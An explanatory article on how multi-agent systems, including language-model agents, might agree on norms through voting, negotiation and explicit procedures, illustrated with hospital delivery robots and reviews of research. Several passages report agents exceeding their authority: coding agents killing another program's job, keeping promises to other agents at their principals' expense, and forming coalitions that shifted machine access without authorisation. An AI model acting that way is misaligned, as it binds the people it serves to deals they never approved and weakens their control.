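# How artificial agents could agree on norms that match human values

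## What does it mean for artificial agents to agree on a norm?

In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues a task with some independence. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person to approve each step. Several agents working in the same surroundings form a multi-agent system. They may share a warehouse, a market or computing time, and sooner or later they interfere with each other. Programs that write software already do. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that held locks on shared resources for too long and agents that killed another program's job to free a machine.

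Groups of artificial agents need rules. People have usually written these rules in advance, but the agents could also choose them by voting, bargaining, or discussing a proposal until everyone accepts it. This idea is older than today's AI systems, and there is a research field devoted to it. Whether the chosen rules would suit the people who have to live with them is a separate and harder question.

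Suppose a hospital has three delivery robots with cameras, which carry medicines for the pharmacy, samples for the laboratory and supplies for the maternity ward. The robots must agree on a single rule about recording: record everywhere (option A), only in corridors (option B) or never (option C). The choice affects safety, privacy and speed. Footage can show how a patient fell or where a box of opioids went, but it also captures people in hospital gowns. Recording could help or hurt speed, because robots that share footage can steer around a blocked corridor, but a robot that has to switch its camera on or off at every doorway loses time. The departments' preferences will vary each time this example appears, because different preferences illustrate different problems.

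### The basic terms

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action in stated conditions, often with a sanction for breaking it. For example, a norm might forbid robots from recording inside a patient's room and bar any robot that does so from the ward for a day. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists the parts of a norm, including its type (such as obligation or prohibition), the condition that activates it, the condition that ends it, and any sanctions. In the example, the norm takes effect when a robot enters the room and ends when the robot leaves.

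A norm has to be breakable. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) calls norms soft constraints because an agent can violate one, and the system then has to notice and respond. If the manufacturer had built the robots without cameras, the hospital would not need a camera norm.

A norm set consists of all the norms in force in a group; much of the literature calls it a normative system. The hospital's norm set might contain the camera rule, a rule that robots give way to stretchers, and a rule that robots report every collision with footage. Norms that each look sensible on their own can conflict. For example, no robot could comply with the collision-reporting rule under option C.

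A value is something people hold to be worth promoting, such as safety, privacy or fairness, and they can judge norms by it. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) formalises this by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of states of the world, for a given agent and a given value. The number is positive when the first state is preferable. If the value is privacy, for example, a day when no camera films a patient is preferable to a day when one does. Norms change which states come about, so researchers can use these numbers to score a norm against a value.

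A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools or messages. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running. Its example is a financial analyst agent that queries a database, fetches external market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. The hospital robots are language-model agents if a language model chooses their next steps and writes their messages to one another.

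The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a landlord who asks an estate agent to let a flat. The pharmacy robot's principal is the pharmacy. The operator is whoever runs an agent and can configure or copy it. This may be someone other than the principal, such as a contractor who maintains all three robots and could change how they all vote without consulting any department. There may also be a user, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. A nurse or a scheduling program that sends a request to the pharmacy robot is its user.

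The distinction between principal and operator also matters in law, though the law is incomplete. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, under the common law, an agent's acts bind the principal when they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority. A human agent also owes the principal duties of loyalty and care, which courts can enforce. Because a program cannot owe duties, they have to rest on a person or company involved in providing or using it. According to the same work, no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model's provider, the suppliers of its software and tools, the organisation that deploys it and the human who reviews it.

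### Imposed, emergent and agreed norms

A group of agents most often gets its norms from a designer. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), designers typically impose norms offline, before the system runs, so that the agents don't have to negotiate and are less likely to come into conflict. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, compare this to traffic law. Imposed norms can become outdated, however. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, point out that nobody can foresee every situation in an open system that never shuts down, and that the mix of agents and the system's aims change over time. Suppose the hospital imposes option B and then opens a wing where beds stand in the corridor. The designers would have to revise the rule and switch the robots to the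 new one.

Norms can also emerge from repeated interaction. Cordova and colleagues give the example of offering one's seat on a bus to an elderly person, which people learn without reading it anywhere. In the hospital, one robot might happen to switch off its camera at ward doors, and the others might copy it. Kampik and colleagues report that most researchers who simulate this process count a habit as a norm once 90% of the population has adopted it. A bare majority is a risky threshold because the group may keep switching between habits.

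Counting behaviour in this way may miss whether agents share a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that agents may act alike out of imitation or calculation, with no shared view of what one ought to do. They had twelve language-model agents play twenty rounds of a game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 points a round and chose how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed. After each round, the experimenters privately asked the agents what contribution was typical and what contribution was acceptable. The agents' answers converged on both questions, but more on the first. In the version with group discussion and choice of partners, the spread of answers in the last rounds was about 0.13 points for what was typical and 0.37 for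 what was acceptable. The models were small and are now old (GPT-4o-mini and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters), and the agents' answers were fed back into their prompts, which itself raised contributions. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a norm from behaviour.

Finally, agents can adopt a norm by an explicit procedure in which somebody proposes a rule, the agents accept or reject it by a known method, and an accepted rule binds them. Boella and colleagues include this possibility in their definition of a normative multi-agent system, where agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the norms specify how, and how far, the agents may modify them. An explicit procedure produces a written, dated rule that people can read and dispute. Emergent norms have no such text, and Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm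 Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, warn that different groups of agents may then follow different norms while each believes its own is the prevailing one.

The line between emergence and agreement is blurry. Kumar and colleagues had groups of five coding agents bid for time on a single shared machine and vote on who should go first. The instructions were to rank mainly by bid and did not mention making rules. The agents used the votes to allocate time and made rules informally as they went. In one exchange, an agent proposed breaking ties by lowest task number and adopted this as its convention, and another agent later cited it as an established rule.

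### The steps of an explicit procedure

A full procedure for agreeing on a norm has five steps: proposal, discussion, ratification, enforcement and revision. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe one in detail in a position paper, but they don't test it.

An agent might propose a change because obeying the current norms keeps causing conflicts, because breaking them is repeatedly the rational choice, or because it sees a rule that would benefit itself or the whole system. The laboratory robot, for example, might find that option C leaves it unable to explain a broken sample, and ask for option B. In this design, it sends its request, with the context and the reason, to a specialised "synthesizer" agent, which drafts the norm.

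The synthesizers then discuss the draft on a board of their own. The synthesizer that wrote it must defend it and may amend it, as long as the amended norm still meets the original request. Each synthesizer sees only part of the system, so discussion can reveal whether a draft that solves one robot's problem would cause trouble elsewhere.

Ratification is the step at which a proposed norm is accepted and becomes binding. Agents can vote, with each casting a ballot and a fixed method turning the ballots into one collective choice. They can also negotiate, exchanging offers until they find a deal that each accepts or break off without one. Or they can use discussion to seek consensus, where all agents, or all honest ones, accept the same option. Morris-Martin and colleagues leave the method open and require only that a preset share of the synthesizers agree. They add a final check by what they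 call the Oracle, a decision-maker that has a view of the whole system and may include a person. They favour human approval where the agents deal directly with people or could do catastrophic harm.

Each agent also needs some basis for its vote. Kampik and colleagues contrast a selfish agent, which votes yes if the change benefits itself, with an altruistic one, which votes yes if it benefits the group. They also describe "value-aware" agents, which can take part in making norms because they can reason about the values that a norm supports. Agents could therefore cast the same three votes on the camera rule for quite different reasons.

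Enforcement begins with telling everyone about the new norm, and then someone has to watch for violations. In the older systems that Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) describe in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, either special monitoring agents applied the sanctions or the agents sanctioned one another. Language-model agents more often have their norms in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. The agent then "enforces" the norms by checking its own plans against those instructions, which is much weaker enforcement than a fine.

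If a large share of the agents violate a norm, Morris-Martin and colleagues propose that the group reconsider it and perhaps remove it. Changing norms can also cause problems. Kampik and colleagues note that an agent may be halfway through a plan that complied with the old norms but not the new ones. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, has run a working version of the procedure with language-model agents, which write laws as short computer programs, test them, vote on them and live under the laws that pass.

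### Where the idea came from

Research on normative multi-agent systems took shape as a field in the 2000s. Boella and colleagues organised an international symposium on it in April 2005, which drew papers from sociology, computer science and formal logic. Their 2006 article introduced a double special issue of selected papers. They took from sociology the problem of how to make a whole system work efficiently while leaving its members their autonomy. They already held that norms need not come from a single legislator and that agents could negotiate them.

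Their preferred tool was deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Bădică and colleagues give the example O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, meaning that agent A is obliged to pay a fee if it enters the park. A program can process such a formula unambiguously, and a designer can prove that certain bad states will never occur if all agents comply. But a person had to translate each norm into logic by hand, which limited who could take part in making rules. In one system from 2013 that Morris-Martin and colleagues discuss, assistant agents proposed regulations and voted on them, while the ordinary agents subject to those regulations had no vote. Morris-Martin and colleagues likewise left the drafting to synthesizers, because ordinary agents would lack the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability. They also decided not to let those agents read the discussion board, since many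 would be unable to follow it.

Language models removed much of that barrier. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents them as a way to reason about norms in context without first encoding the norms in a formal language. A language-model agent can read a proposed camera rule, object to it, draft an amendment and explain it to the others in ordinary language. But norms expressed this way are less precise. Bădică and colleagues observe that when a prompt tells a model to respect privacy, nobody can establish exactly how the model interprets privacy. A logical version of option B would list the parts of the map that count as corridors, whereas three language models could all vote for "corridors only" and still disagree about whether a curtained bay at the end of a corridor counts as part of it.

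### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose the three robots vote unanimously for option A. If each robot faithfully represents its department, the vote is some evidence that no department with a robot objects. It is no evidence of what patients and visitors think, since they also appear in the footage but have no robot. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists three things that might distinguish a norm from other rules, namely acceptance by the relevant community, usefulness for cooperation in a real setting, and origin in a legitimate process. In a hospital, the relevant community is surely made up of people. The robots' acceptance could stand in for those people's acceptance only if someone had checked that it matches what they think.

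Stability and universal compliance do not show that a norm is good. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work on human societies to argue that a group can make almost any arbitrary rule stable by enforcing it. In their experiment, they gave groups of language-model agents norms such as replacing the word "because" with the invented word "brimble", and had the groups refuse to share their reasoning with a newcomer who did not comply. This gave the newcomer a real incentive to follow a rule that was pointless in itself. Wynn and colleagues do not regard such rules as worthless, since in human societies they seem to help hold the wider system of norms together. But a group can enforce a harmful rule in the same way.

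Agents may also bind their principals to agreements the principals never approved. Some of the coding agents that Kumar and colleagues studied gave up a better place in the queue to keep a promise to another agent. One of them explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". The person waiting on that agent's program got less favourable access to the machine under a deal nobody had asked them about, even though keeping such a promise would be admirable in a colleague. In a small share of rounds, agents formed coalitions that favoured a partner over others with similar claims, which shifted access from some principals to others without anyone authorising it.

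Kumar and colleagues state that they have not established whether the agents' self-made rules improve or worsen the collective outcome. The agents' ballots cannot show this. Finding out would require measuring how the rules affect missed deadlines, progress on the tasks and each agent's share of machine time, and comparing the results with those of a central scheduler.

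## How can agents vote on a set of norms?

Before agents can vote on a norm, someone has to decide which options go on the ballot and how to count the votes. Either decision can change the outcome even if no agent changes its mind.

### What goes on the ballot

In the simplest ballot, each agent votes yes to adopt one proposed norm or no to keep the status quo, meaning the norms already in force. The hospital robots could vote this way on whether to give way to stretchers. They could settle several norms by voting on each in turn, but norms often depend on each other. A robot may want the collision-reporting rule only if the group also allows cameras in corridors, and it can't express that condition with a yes or no. Separate majorities can even approve norms that contradict each other.

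Voting on whole norm sets avoids this problem, because each option is complete. But each optional norm can be in or out of the set, so n optional norms give 2 to the power n possible sets. Three norms give 8 sets, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Ruling out contradictory sets shortens the list, though rarely by enough. For example, if the three norms are a ban on recording, priority for stretchers and a duty to report collisions with footage, the ban contradicts the duty. Removing the two sets that contain both leaves six. A robot could rank six sets, but nobody could sensibly check its ranking of a thousand. The ranking would probably be unreliable too. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which language models voted inconsistently and the order of the options affected their votes.

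Somebody therefore has to shorten the list before the vote, and a computer can help. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2022) describes work that treated choosing norms as an optimisation problem, where the aim was to maximise values and constraints excluded conflicting norms. Whoever compiles the shortlist has considerable power, because the agents can't vote for a set that isn't on it.

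Some norms contain a number, such as a speed limit, a tax rate or a fine, so agents can each name a figure instead of choosing from a list.

### Counting the same ballots in different ways

Suppose the hospital has expanded its fleet to nine robots, and they are voting on the camera rule. The pharmacy wants as much footage as possible because opioids have gone missing, while the maternity ward wants as little as possible. The laboratory wants corridor footage to explain broken samples, but it would rather have no cameras than cameras that film patients' names on its labels. Each robot ranks the options as its department does.

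| Robots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (pharmacy) | A: everywhere | B: corridors only | C: never |
| 3 (maternity) | C: never | B: corridors only | A: everywhere |
| 2 (laboratory) | B: corridors only | C: never | A: everywhere |

Plurality voting counts only first choices. Option A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B, although five of the nine robots rank A last.

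The Borda rule uses each voter's whole ranking. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), which tests whether language models cast false ballots, explains the rule to its voters this way. With the three options here, a first place earns two points and a second place one, so B wins with 11 points, while A and C get 8 each.

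Condorcet methods compare the options two at a time. Five robots prefer B to A and four prefer A to B, so B wins that contest. B also beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. An option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) calls a voting method Condorcet consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Sometimes none exists, because the majority preferences form a cycle. The Copeland rule, a simple Condorcet method, gives an option one point for each contest it wins, so B wins with two points, while C gets one and A gets none.

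Borda and Copeland agree on these ballots, but they can pick different winners. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of an option's Borda score, which counts the voters who prefer it to each rival and adds up the counts. B's 11 points come from the five robots that prefer it to A and the six that prefer it to C. Copeland ignores the size of these majorities. Suppose the pharmacy buys two more robots with the same ranking as its others. Six of the eleven robots now put A first, so A beats both rivals by six to five and wins under Copeland. B still wins under Borda, by 13 points to A's 12. A hospital that cares about the five robots that rank A last might prefer Borda, while one that thinks a majority should get its way would prefer Copeland. Under either rule, the hospital should ask why buying two robots should affect a decision about patients'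 privacy.

Under approval voting, each agent marks every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. An agent's ranking alone doesn't determine which options it will mark. In the example of the nine robots, the maternity robots might approve only C and the laboratory robots B and C. B then wins with six marks if the pharmacy robots approve A and B, but C wins with five if they approve only A. The rankings in the table can therefore lead to any of the three camera rules, depending on the voting rule and on which options the pharmacy robots find acceptable.

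### Supermajorities and the status quo

A supermajority rule keeps the current norms unless more than a bare majority, such as two-thirds, votes to change them. Under a two-thirds rule, a change needs six votes from nine robots. If the hospital already records everywhere, a proposal to record only in corridors gets five votes and fails, although most robots prefer it. If the hospital has no cameras, the same proposal gets six votes and passes. The hospital therefore ends up recording everywhere or only in corridors, depending on which norm it started with.

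If a change needs q votes out of n, any n − q + 1 voters can block it. Here, four can, which is the size of the pharmacy's fleet. There are good reasons to allow this. Changing norms can disrupt agents halfway through a plan, and a narrow majority should perhaps not be able to overrule a large minority whenever it likes. But a supermajority rule makes bad norms as hard to change as good ones, which is a serious drawback if the first norms were a guess.

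The rule also has to specify how absent voters count. Kaesberg recounts a 1994 study by Jones of a citizens' task force on a controversial public housing proposal. In its first year the task force worked by consensus, and some members were unhappy with the result. In its second year it required a two-thirds majority. Members felt they had more influence, but the arrangement eventually failed because some stayed away strategically. Robots can also be absent unintentionally, for example because of a flat battery. If the threshold is two-thirds of all members, a missing robot has the same effect as a vote against.

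### Voting on a number

Suppose the nine robots also need a corridor speed limit. The maternity robots' ideal is 0.6 metres per second, the laboratory robots' is 1.0 and the pharmacy robots' is 1.6. Suppose too that each robot likes a limit less the further it is from that robot's ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked, because a graph of the robot's satisfaction against the speed limit rises to one peak and then falls.

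The median is the middle figure when the ideals are listed in order. Here it is the fifth of nine, or 1.0, and no other limit can beat it in a majority vote. The three maternity robots and two laboratory robots prefer 1.0 to anything higher, and the two laboratory robots and four pharmacy robots prefer it to anything lower. B beat both other options in the camera vote for the same reason. The three options run from the most recording to the least, and each robot's preferences have a single peak on that scale.

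The median is also hard to shift by exaggerating. If the pharmacy robots asked for 5 metres per second, the average of the nine figures would rise from about 1.1 to 2.6, but the median would still be 1.0.

This argument fails if preferences have more than one peak. A department might like both 0.6, slow enough for a robot to move among patients, and 1.6, fast enough to finish a round on one battery charge, but dislike everything in between. The argument also covers only one number at a time. Agents can take the median of each number in a norm set separately, but another combination may beat the result in a majority vote.

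### Searching for norm sets and then voting

A later version of the paper by Riad and colleagues combines a search for good norm sets with a vote among them, and tests this on a simulated tax system. The simulation has 200 citizens and a government. Each citizen starts with random wealth between 0 and 100 and belongs to one of five wealth groups of equal size. Some citizens evade tax, and those the government catches pay the tax plus a fine. The government adds 5% to the money it collects and hands the total back to the citizens. Four norms set twelve numbers: the five groups' tax rates, their five shares of the money handed back, the proportion of evaders caught, and the fine.

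The government and four of the groups each have a value, which the model expresses as a formula to maximise:

- The government values equality, calculated as 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.
- The middle group values fairness, which has an odd definition here: the score rises with the proportion of tax evaders who are in the poorest group.
- The richest group wants a large share of total wealth.
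- The second-richest group wants large gains relative to the money available for redistribution.
- The poorest group wants a low tax rate.

The second-poorest group has no value of its own, so that the researchers could see how the other groups' values affected it.

These values conflict, so Riad and colleagues looked for norm sets that no other set dominates. One set dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The undominated sets form the Pareto front, and moving from one of them to another always means giving up some of one value to gain some of another. An evolutionary algorithm searches for this front. It starts with random norm sets, scores them in the simulation, keeps the better ones, recombines and slightly alters them, and repeats the process with the new sets. The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times, for 500 generations each time.

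They compared four such algorithms by hypervolume, which is higher when the sets an algorithm finds lie further from the worst results. With only equality and fairness to balance, NSGA-II had the best average at 0.90. MOEA/DD and SPEA2 both scored about 0.86, with no statistically significant difference between them, and MOMBI2 scored 0.03. With all five values, MOEA/DD (0.39) and MOMBI2 (0.38) did best, followed by SPEA2 (0.34) and NSGA-II (0.32). The quality of the shortlist therefore depends on the choice of algorithm, which is made early and without a vote by the citizens.

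Each citizen then votes for one norm set from the front, and the set with the most votes wins, as in ordinary plurality voting. Each citizen picks a norm to prioritise at random, rather than according to its values, and votes for the set in which that norm's number is highest, using its own group's figure where groups have separate ones. Taken literally, this means a citizen who prioritises the tax norm votes for the highest tax on its own group. The method also seems to favour norms that apply equally to everyone. If the picks are evenly spread over the four norms, about 50 citizens will prioritise the catch rate and all vote for the same set, while the 50 or so who prioritise the tax norm will split their votes among five groups' favourites. The chosen sets do have high catch rates, between 92% and nearly 100%.

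These catch rates are also puzzling because the scenario caps the rate at 50%. The groups' shares of the redistributed money should add up to 100%, but in the set chosen for five values they add up to 372%. These problems make the paper's main comparison hard to judge. Montes and Sierra had earlier optimised one value at a time in a similar scenario. Optimising for equality scored 0.95 on equality and 0 on fairness, while optimising for fairness scored 0.93 on fairness and 0.59 on equality. Riad and colleagues report a single set that scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, which looks like a much better balance. Some of the improvement may come from that set catching 92% of evaders, compared with 44% and 45% in Montes and Sierra's results.

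The set chosen for five values is also hard on the poorest group. This group wanted a low tax rate but pays 70.5%, the highest rate. The second-poorest group, which has no value of its own, pays the lowest, 12.4%. So a norm set on the Pareto front can still treat one group very badly, and a vote based on random priorities does not protect that group.

### Voting in self-organising institutions

The citizens in that model vote from a finished list. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) simulated agents that vote repeatedly on a rule while living under it. The paper bases its design on Elinor Ostrom's work. Ostrom studied how communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere managed shared resources, and identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. The third is that the people affected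 by the rules should take part in choosing and changing them.

Pitt and colleagues wrote six of the principles in the Event Calculus, a formal logic for working out what is true after a series of events. In their version, an agent has the power to vote if the ballot is open and the agent belongs to the institution and has not already voted. Another agent, the "head", is obliged to declare the result that follows from the ballots and the voting rule in force. The members can also vote on which voting rule to use, such as plurality or Borda, but they need some fixed rule for counting that vote.

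In the simulation, 100 members drew on a common pool that refilled at varying rates. They voted on whether to share it by queue, which let those at the front take what they had asked for, or by ration, which capped everyone's allocation. They tended to vote for the queue when the pool was nearly full and for the ration otherwise. In one test, all the members obeyed the rules but half of the agents outside the institution stole from the pool. When an outside decision-maker chose the sharing method, only about a fifth of the 100 institutions lasted well beyond 140 steps, even with close policing of outsiders. All 100 lasted to the end when the members voted instead.

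This result supports voting less strongly than it appears to, because the members voted at every step, while the outside decision-maker chose a method only once every 50 steps. The voting institutions may have lasted because their rule changed quickly, and an outsider who reacted as fast might have done equally well. Voting also did little good without enforcement. In a second test, half of the members were prepared to take more than their allocation, and some took the wrong amount by mistake. Four-fifths of the voting institutions then exhausted their pool before step 140, and the rest lasted little more than 300 steps.

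### Voting rules for language-model agents

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems of language-model agents and found that most left the decision to a single agent or used plurality voting. They built GEDI, a software module that collects ranked ballots and can count them under several voting rules. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, mistakenly credit GEDI to Deshpande and Jin and say that it uses the Copeland and Schulze rules. The original paper includes neither rule, though it tests two other Condorcet methods, minimax and ranked pairs.

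In the main experiment, ten agents running on the same model each ranked the answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Zhao and colleagues compared the group's top answer with that of one agent picked at random. On MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 82.5% with plurality and to 81.9% with each of the other ranked rules. Several mid-sized models gained almost nothing. Where voting did help, three agents were usually enough to show a benefit. Overall, whether the agents voted mattered more than which ranked rule they used.

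The form of the ballot made a larger difference. When agents had to score each answer as well as rank it, and the highest total score decided the result, most of the smaller models did worse than a single agent picked at random. On a set of science questions, Mistral-7b's accuracy fell from 71% to 53%. These models are now old, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

The ranked rules may have performed so similarly because the agents in each group were copies of one model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) proves that many well-known voting rules select the same winner if all the rankings come from one random process that meets a consistency condition. Ten copies of GPT-4 answering a chemistry question are probably close to that case. The choice of rule matters most among agents that are far from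 it, such as robots that represent departments with opposed interests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that exam questions also have correct answers, and suggest building a benchmark that measures how well a group's decision represents its members' preferences.

They also replaced some of the ten agents with agents that voted at random. Most voting rules held up until about four had been replaced, and plurality was surprisingly robust. But plurality was worse than Borda and ranked pairs at putting wrong answers at the bottom of the group's ranking. A group choosing norms may care more about avoiding the worst option than about finding the best, and in the hospital, plurality selected the camera rule, which most of the robots ranked last.

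## How can agents negotiate a norm?

A vote picks one option from a fixed list and binds even the agents that voted against it. In a negotiation, agents can change the options, trade a concession on one norm for a concession on another, or walk away. Every party must then accept the norm, so any one of the five robots that ranked recording everywhere last could have blocked it. The drawback is that a party with little to lose from walking away can hold out for better terms.

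### From desires to an accepted norm

In *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre describe a process they call the social delegation cycle. Agents begin with separate desires and negotiate a shared goal. They then negotiate a norm, made up of obligations and sanctions, that would achieve the goal. Finally, each agent decides whether to accept the norm.

Suppose the pharmacy robot must trace missing opioids, the laboratory robot must explain broken samples, and the maternity robot must keep patients from being filmed. They bargain in turns. One robot makes a proposal, and the others accept or reject it in a fixed order. If any robot rejects it, the proposal fails, and the next robot either makes a new one or ends the talks. No robot may make the same proposal twice.

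The robots first use this procedure to settle on a shared goal. In the model, they may propose only goals that merge the agents' desires under certain conditions. If all the desires are compatible, the goal must include them all. If two agents' desires conflict, the goal cannot give one of them everything it wants. For example, the robots might agree that staff should be able to trace any loss in a corridor, and that no camera should film a patient's room.

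They then use the same procedure to negotiate the norm. A proposed norm must achieve the shared goal if every agent meets all its obligations, old and new, and those obligations must be possible to meet all at once. The sanctions must be things the agents dislike. For example, a proposal could oblige each robot to record in corridors and switch off its camera at ward doors. Any robot that failed to do so would be sent to the back of the queue for the charging point.

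An agent accepts the norm if it is both effective and stable. An effective norm fulfils a desire of the agent's that would otherwise go unfulfilled. A stable norm is one that each of the other agents does best to obey as long as everyone else obeys. The sanction is there to make the norm stable. Recording drains a robot's battery, and all three robots can use the shared footage, so without a sanction each would do best by leaving the recording to the others. A robot that does this loses its place in the charging queue, which makes not recording less attractive. Some norms need no sanction, such as driving on the right, because a driver gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right.

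Boella and van der Torre illustrate the bargaining with three agents that have five tasks to share. Agent 1 can do tasks 1 to 3, agent 2 can do tasks 2 to 4, and agent 3 can do tasks 3 to 5. Each agent would rather do nothing, but cares more that the tasks it can't do get done. Agent 1 offers to do task 1 if agent 2 does task 2 and agent 3 does tasks 3 to 5. Agent 2 accepts, but agent 3 refuses. Agent 2 then offers to do task 3 as well, and the others accept.

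In this model, an agent's power comes from what it can do. Only agent 1 can do task 1. This may be a burden, because no other agent can take over the task, or an advantage, because the others can't reach the goal without it. Boella and van der Torre suggest that such differences matter only when agents divide up the obligations, since all agents are in the same position when they choose a goal. That seems optimistic, because an agent with a rare ability can also reject every shared goal except the one it likes best, and the others can't easily carry on without it.

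The paper describes accepting a norm as judging that its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, but the formal condition for an effective norm requires only one newly fulfilled desire. If that condition is taken literally, the maternity robot would accept a norm that satisfied one minor desire and frustrated several important ones. The model also treats sanctions as automatic, so it doesn't cover how violations are detected.

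Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008), in *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, turned the cycle into a communication protocol and added a first step in which agents declare their goals and what they can do. Their example is a group of nearly 200 EverQuest players who joined forces against a monster that the game's makers had meant to be unkillable. To accept a norm, an agent has to name the declared goal that the norm achieves. This record would be useful if robots represented hospital departments, because the head of the maternity ward could read which goal the ward's robot had claimed to serve and object if it was the wrong one.

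### Making offers by revising a norm

The social delegation cycle defines which norms agents may propose, but it doesn't give them a method for finding a good offer or deciding when to concede. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) provides one. This framework is unrelated to the voting model of Riad and colleagues, which is also called NOVA.

A norm in Nova has a type (commitment, prohibition or authorisation), a subject who must follow or may use it, an object to whom the subject answers, a condition, and an action. For example, a hospital might authorise a government agency to read patients' records if the agency presents a national security case. The hospital violates the norm if the agency presents its case and still can't get the records, so an authorisation is stronger than ordinary permission.

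The agents represent values with an ontology, a vocabulary that records how its terms relate. They can use it to state that an action promotes or demotes a value, or that one condition is better than another for a given value. For instance, written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy but worse for patient safety, because it takes longer to obtain in an emergency. The agents share the vocabulary, but each keeps its preferences private and gives its values weights that add up to 1.

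An agent makes a counteroffer by revising the norm it has just received. It can change who the norm applies to, change the condition or the action, or change the type, such as turning an authorisation into a prohibition. To score a revision, the agent adds the weights of the values that the revision serves better and subtracts the weights of those it serves worse. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. Restricting access from the whole agency to a single officer serves privacy better and national security worse, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the hospital. If the agency gives privacy 0.3 and national security 0.7, the same revision scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for the agency.

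The agent builds a map of possible offers by chaining revisions with positive scores. It starts with offers that are many improvements away from its opponent's, and moves to less ambitious ones as the deadline approaches. Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the opponent's latest. It accepts as soon as the opponent's offer scores at least as well as the one it was about to make.

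In an example from Aydoğan and colleagues, an agency asks a hospital for unconditional access to patient information, and the hospital proposes a ban instead. The agency then offers to present a national security case each time it wants access. The hospital accepts this condition but limits access to a single officer. A vote between the two opening offers could not have produced this norm, because neither included the condition or the limit to one officer.

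They tested Nova on 16 computer science students, who each played the government agency against a program that played the hospital. Seven students had the hard task of winning unrestricted access. The other nine could settle for access by one officer who had to present a case. Each student negotiated once against Nova and once against a baseline program, for five minutes each time. The baseline also started from the offer that was best for the hospital, but it conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left and chose at random among offers at the same level.

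| Average result | Hard task: Nova | Hard task: baseline | Easier task: Nova | Easier task: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score of both parties (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds needed | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| How collaborative the program seemed (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| How much sense its moves made (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

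Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster than the baseline, but neither the joint scores nor the numbers of rounds differ significantly at the usual 95% level. The three kinds of rating differ significantly for the easier task but not for the hard one. With only seven participants, one student's ratings can make a large difference, and one student gave Nova 1 out of 10 and the baseline 10 for similar agreements.

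The joint scores may also reflect how often the students reached a deal rather than how good the deals were. Three students in each group failed to reach a deal with the baseline. If those failures counted as zero, the completed deals with the baseline averaged about 0.49 in both groups, almost the same as Nova's 0.50. Reaching more deals is still useful, but it is a different advantage from reaching better ones. The printed instructions also told every student to negotiate with Nova first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results against the baseline.

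Patients took no part in this negotiation. The hospital's program represented their privacy interests, and their consent was one of the conditions that the two sides could agree to drop. The students with the hard task had to get that condition removed.

### What each side gets without a deal

Several norms may be acceptable to both parties, who will usually prefer different ones. Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing between them. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement. It discards any option that leaves either party worse off than that, then picks the one with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If an option is worth u₁ and u₂ to the two parties and the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), this product is (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

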